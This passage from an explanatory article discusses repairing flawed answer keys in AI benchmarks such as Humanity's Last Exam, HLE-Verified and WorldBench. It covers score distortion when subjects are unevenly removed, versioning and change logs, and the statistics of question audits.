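- The exam accepted questions that models failed. An easy question with a wrong key could pass this test because models that answered it correctly were marked wrong. Correcting the key makes it easy again.
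- Some new keys may match the models' answers without being right.
- The other questions include uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong keys.

To separate these explanations, specialists who haven't seen any model's answers could solve a random sample of the repaired questions.

Removing ambiguous questions can also unbalance a benchmark, as it did in POPE, where the corrected version has fewer "yes" than "no" correct answers. In HLE-Verified, removing them would change the mix of subjects. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, experts accepted the wording of more than 92% in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but were uncertain about roughly 67–77% in physics, engineering and the humanities. The team also concentrated its repairs on mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science, so many questions in other subjects stayed uncertain.

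Zhai and colleagues argue that leaving out a valid question mainly reduces coverage, while including a flawed one distorts the results. That is a good reason to remove doubtful questions within a subject, but doing so can distort the overall score if some subjects lose more questions than others. Suppose a model scores 50% in mathematics and 30% in the humanities. If cleaning changes the mix from half and half to 70% mathematics, its overall score rises from 40% to 44% with no change in ability. The publisher can prevent this by calculating a score for each subject and weighting it by the subject's original share of the questions. For a yes/no benchmark, balanced accuracy serves the same purpose.

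### Publishing a corrected version

A corrected benchmark needs a new version number, because a score means little if readers can't tell which questions and answer keys it is based on. Even HLE-Verified's counts changed within two weeks.

The publisher should also release a record of every change, with the question's identifier, the old and new content, the fault, the evidence and the date. HLE-Verified's records include much of this. They show whether the question, explanation or answer changed, give the type of fault and a short note, and label each question as verified, revised or uncertain. The publisher should keep the old answer keys available for the memorisation test described earlier.

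Scale AI, one of the two organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, describes the exam's clean-up in a dated note on its leaderboard page (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The first public version had 2,700 questions. The organisers invited readers to report errors and removed questions with confirmed errors. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, replaced some of the deleted questions from a backup pool, and finalised the set at 2,500 in April 2025. The older leaderboard is still available as "HLE-preview".

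According to Scale AI, models scored about the same on both versions. But the update combined two kinds of removal with new questions, so their effects on scores could have cancelled out. Releasing the corrections before the other changes would have made it possible to measure each effect. Phan and colleagues also planned a separate version, HLE-Rolling, for regular corrections and new questions, so the original could stay fixed.

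Scores from before a benchmark was changed also need a label. Bench Labs' *Dataset cleanup v2*, the change log of a small text benchmark, marks every earlier score as "stale" and links it to the version of the data it came from. The scores stay visible, with a warning not to trust them until someone tests the models again. Companies that publish scores can help by naming the version they used. For example, Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 has a footnote that explains what HLE-Verified is.

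Side by side, an old and a new score show the total change but not its cause. If the publisher has rewritten questions and rerun the models, three scores are more useful:

- the saved answers marked with the old keys
- the same answers marked with the new keys, without the removed or rewritten questions
- a new run on the complete corrected version

The first two differ because of the changed keys and the missing questions. The last two differ because of the rewritten questions and anything else that changed in the new run, such as the prompt.

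### Preventing flaws before release

Flawed questions are easiest to repair before anyone has published a score. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *WorldBench* how they checked a benchmark of 2,000 four-option picture questions while building it. The annotators revised each question until at least one leading model failed it, which encourages hard questions but also flawed ones.

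The team therefore reviewed all the questions and their explanations by hand in several rounds, rewording unclear ones and checking that only one option was right. Volunteers from outside the annotation team then audited 100 randomly chosen questions and wrote down every problem they noticed. The team turned these notes into general rules for a good question.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applied the rules to the whole benchmark. When it judged a question faulty, it suggested a revision and explained why. The team accepted the revision only if they agreed with the explanation and thought the revision improved the question. If they agreed about the fault but not the solution, they redesigned the question themselves. The volunteers' work on 100 questions could therefore improve all 2,000.

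An audit of 100 questions is more useful for finding common types of flaw than for estimating how many questions are flawed. A type that affects 3% of questions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but a type that affects 1% has only a 63% chance. If the volunteers had found flaws in five questions, the Wilson interval for the share of flawed questions would run from 2.2% to 11.2%, or from about 43 to 224 questions in the whole benchmark.

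An auditor needs a new random sample to find out how many flaws remain after repairs. Phan and colleagues first audited 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found common weaknesses, such as open-ended formats and answers that depended on rounded numbers. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then audited another 300. After both rounds, they estimated that experts still disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, or about 385 of the 2,500.

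Builders should also publish which models they used to select questions, as Yin and colleagues did for WorldBench. They tested every group of questions they list on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, but tested none on Anthropic's models. Annotators kept revising questions until a tested model failed, so WorldBench may be harder for those three companies' models than for equally capable ones from Anthropic.
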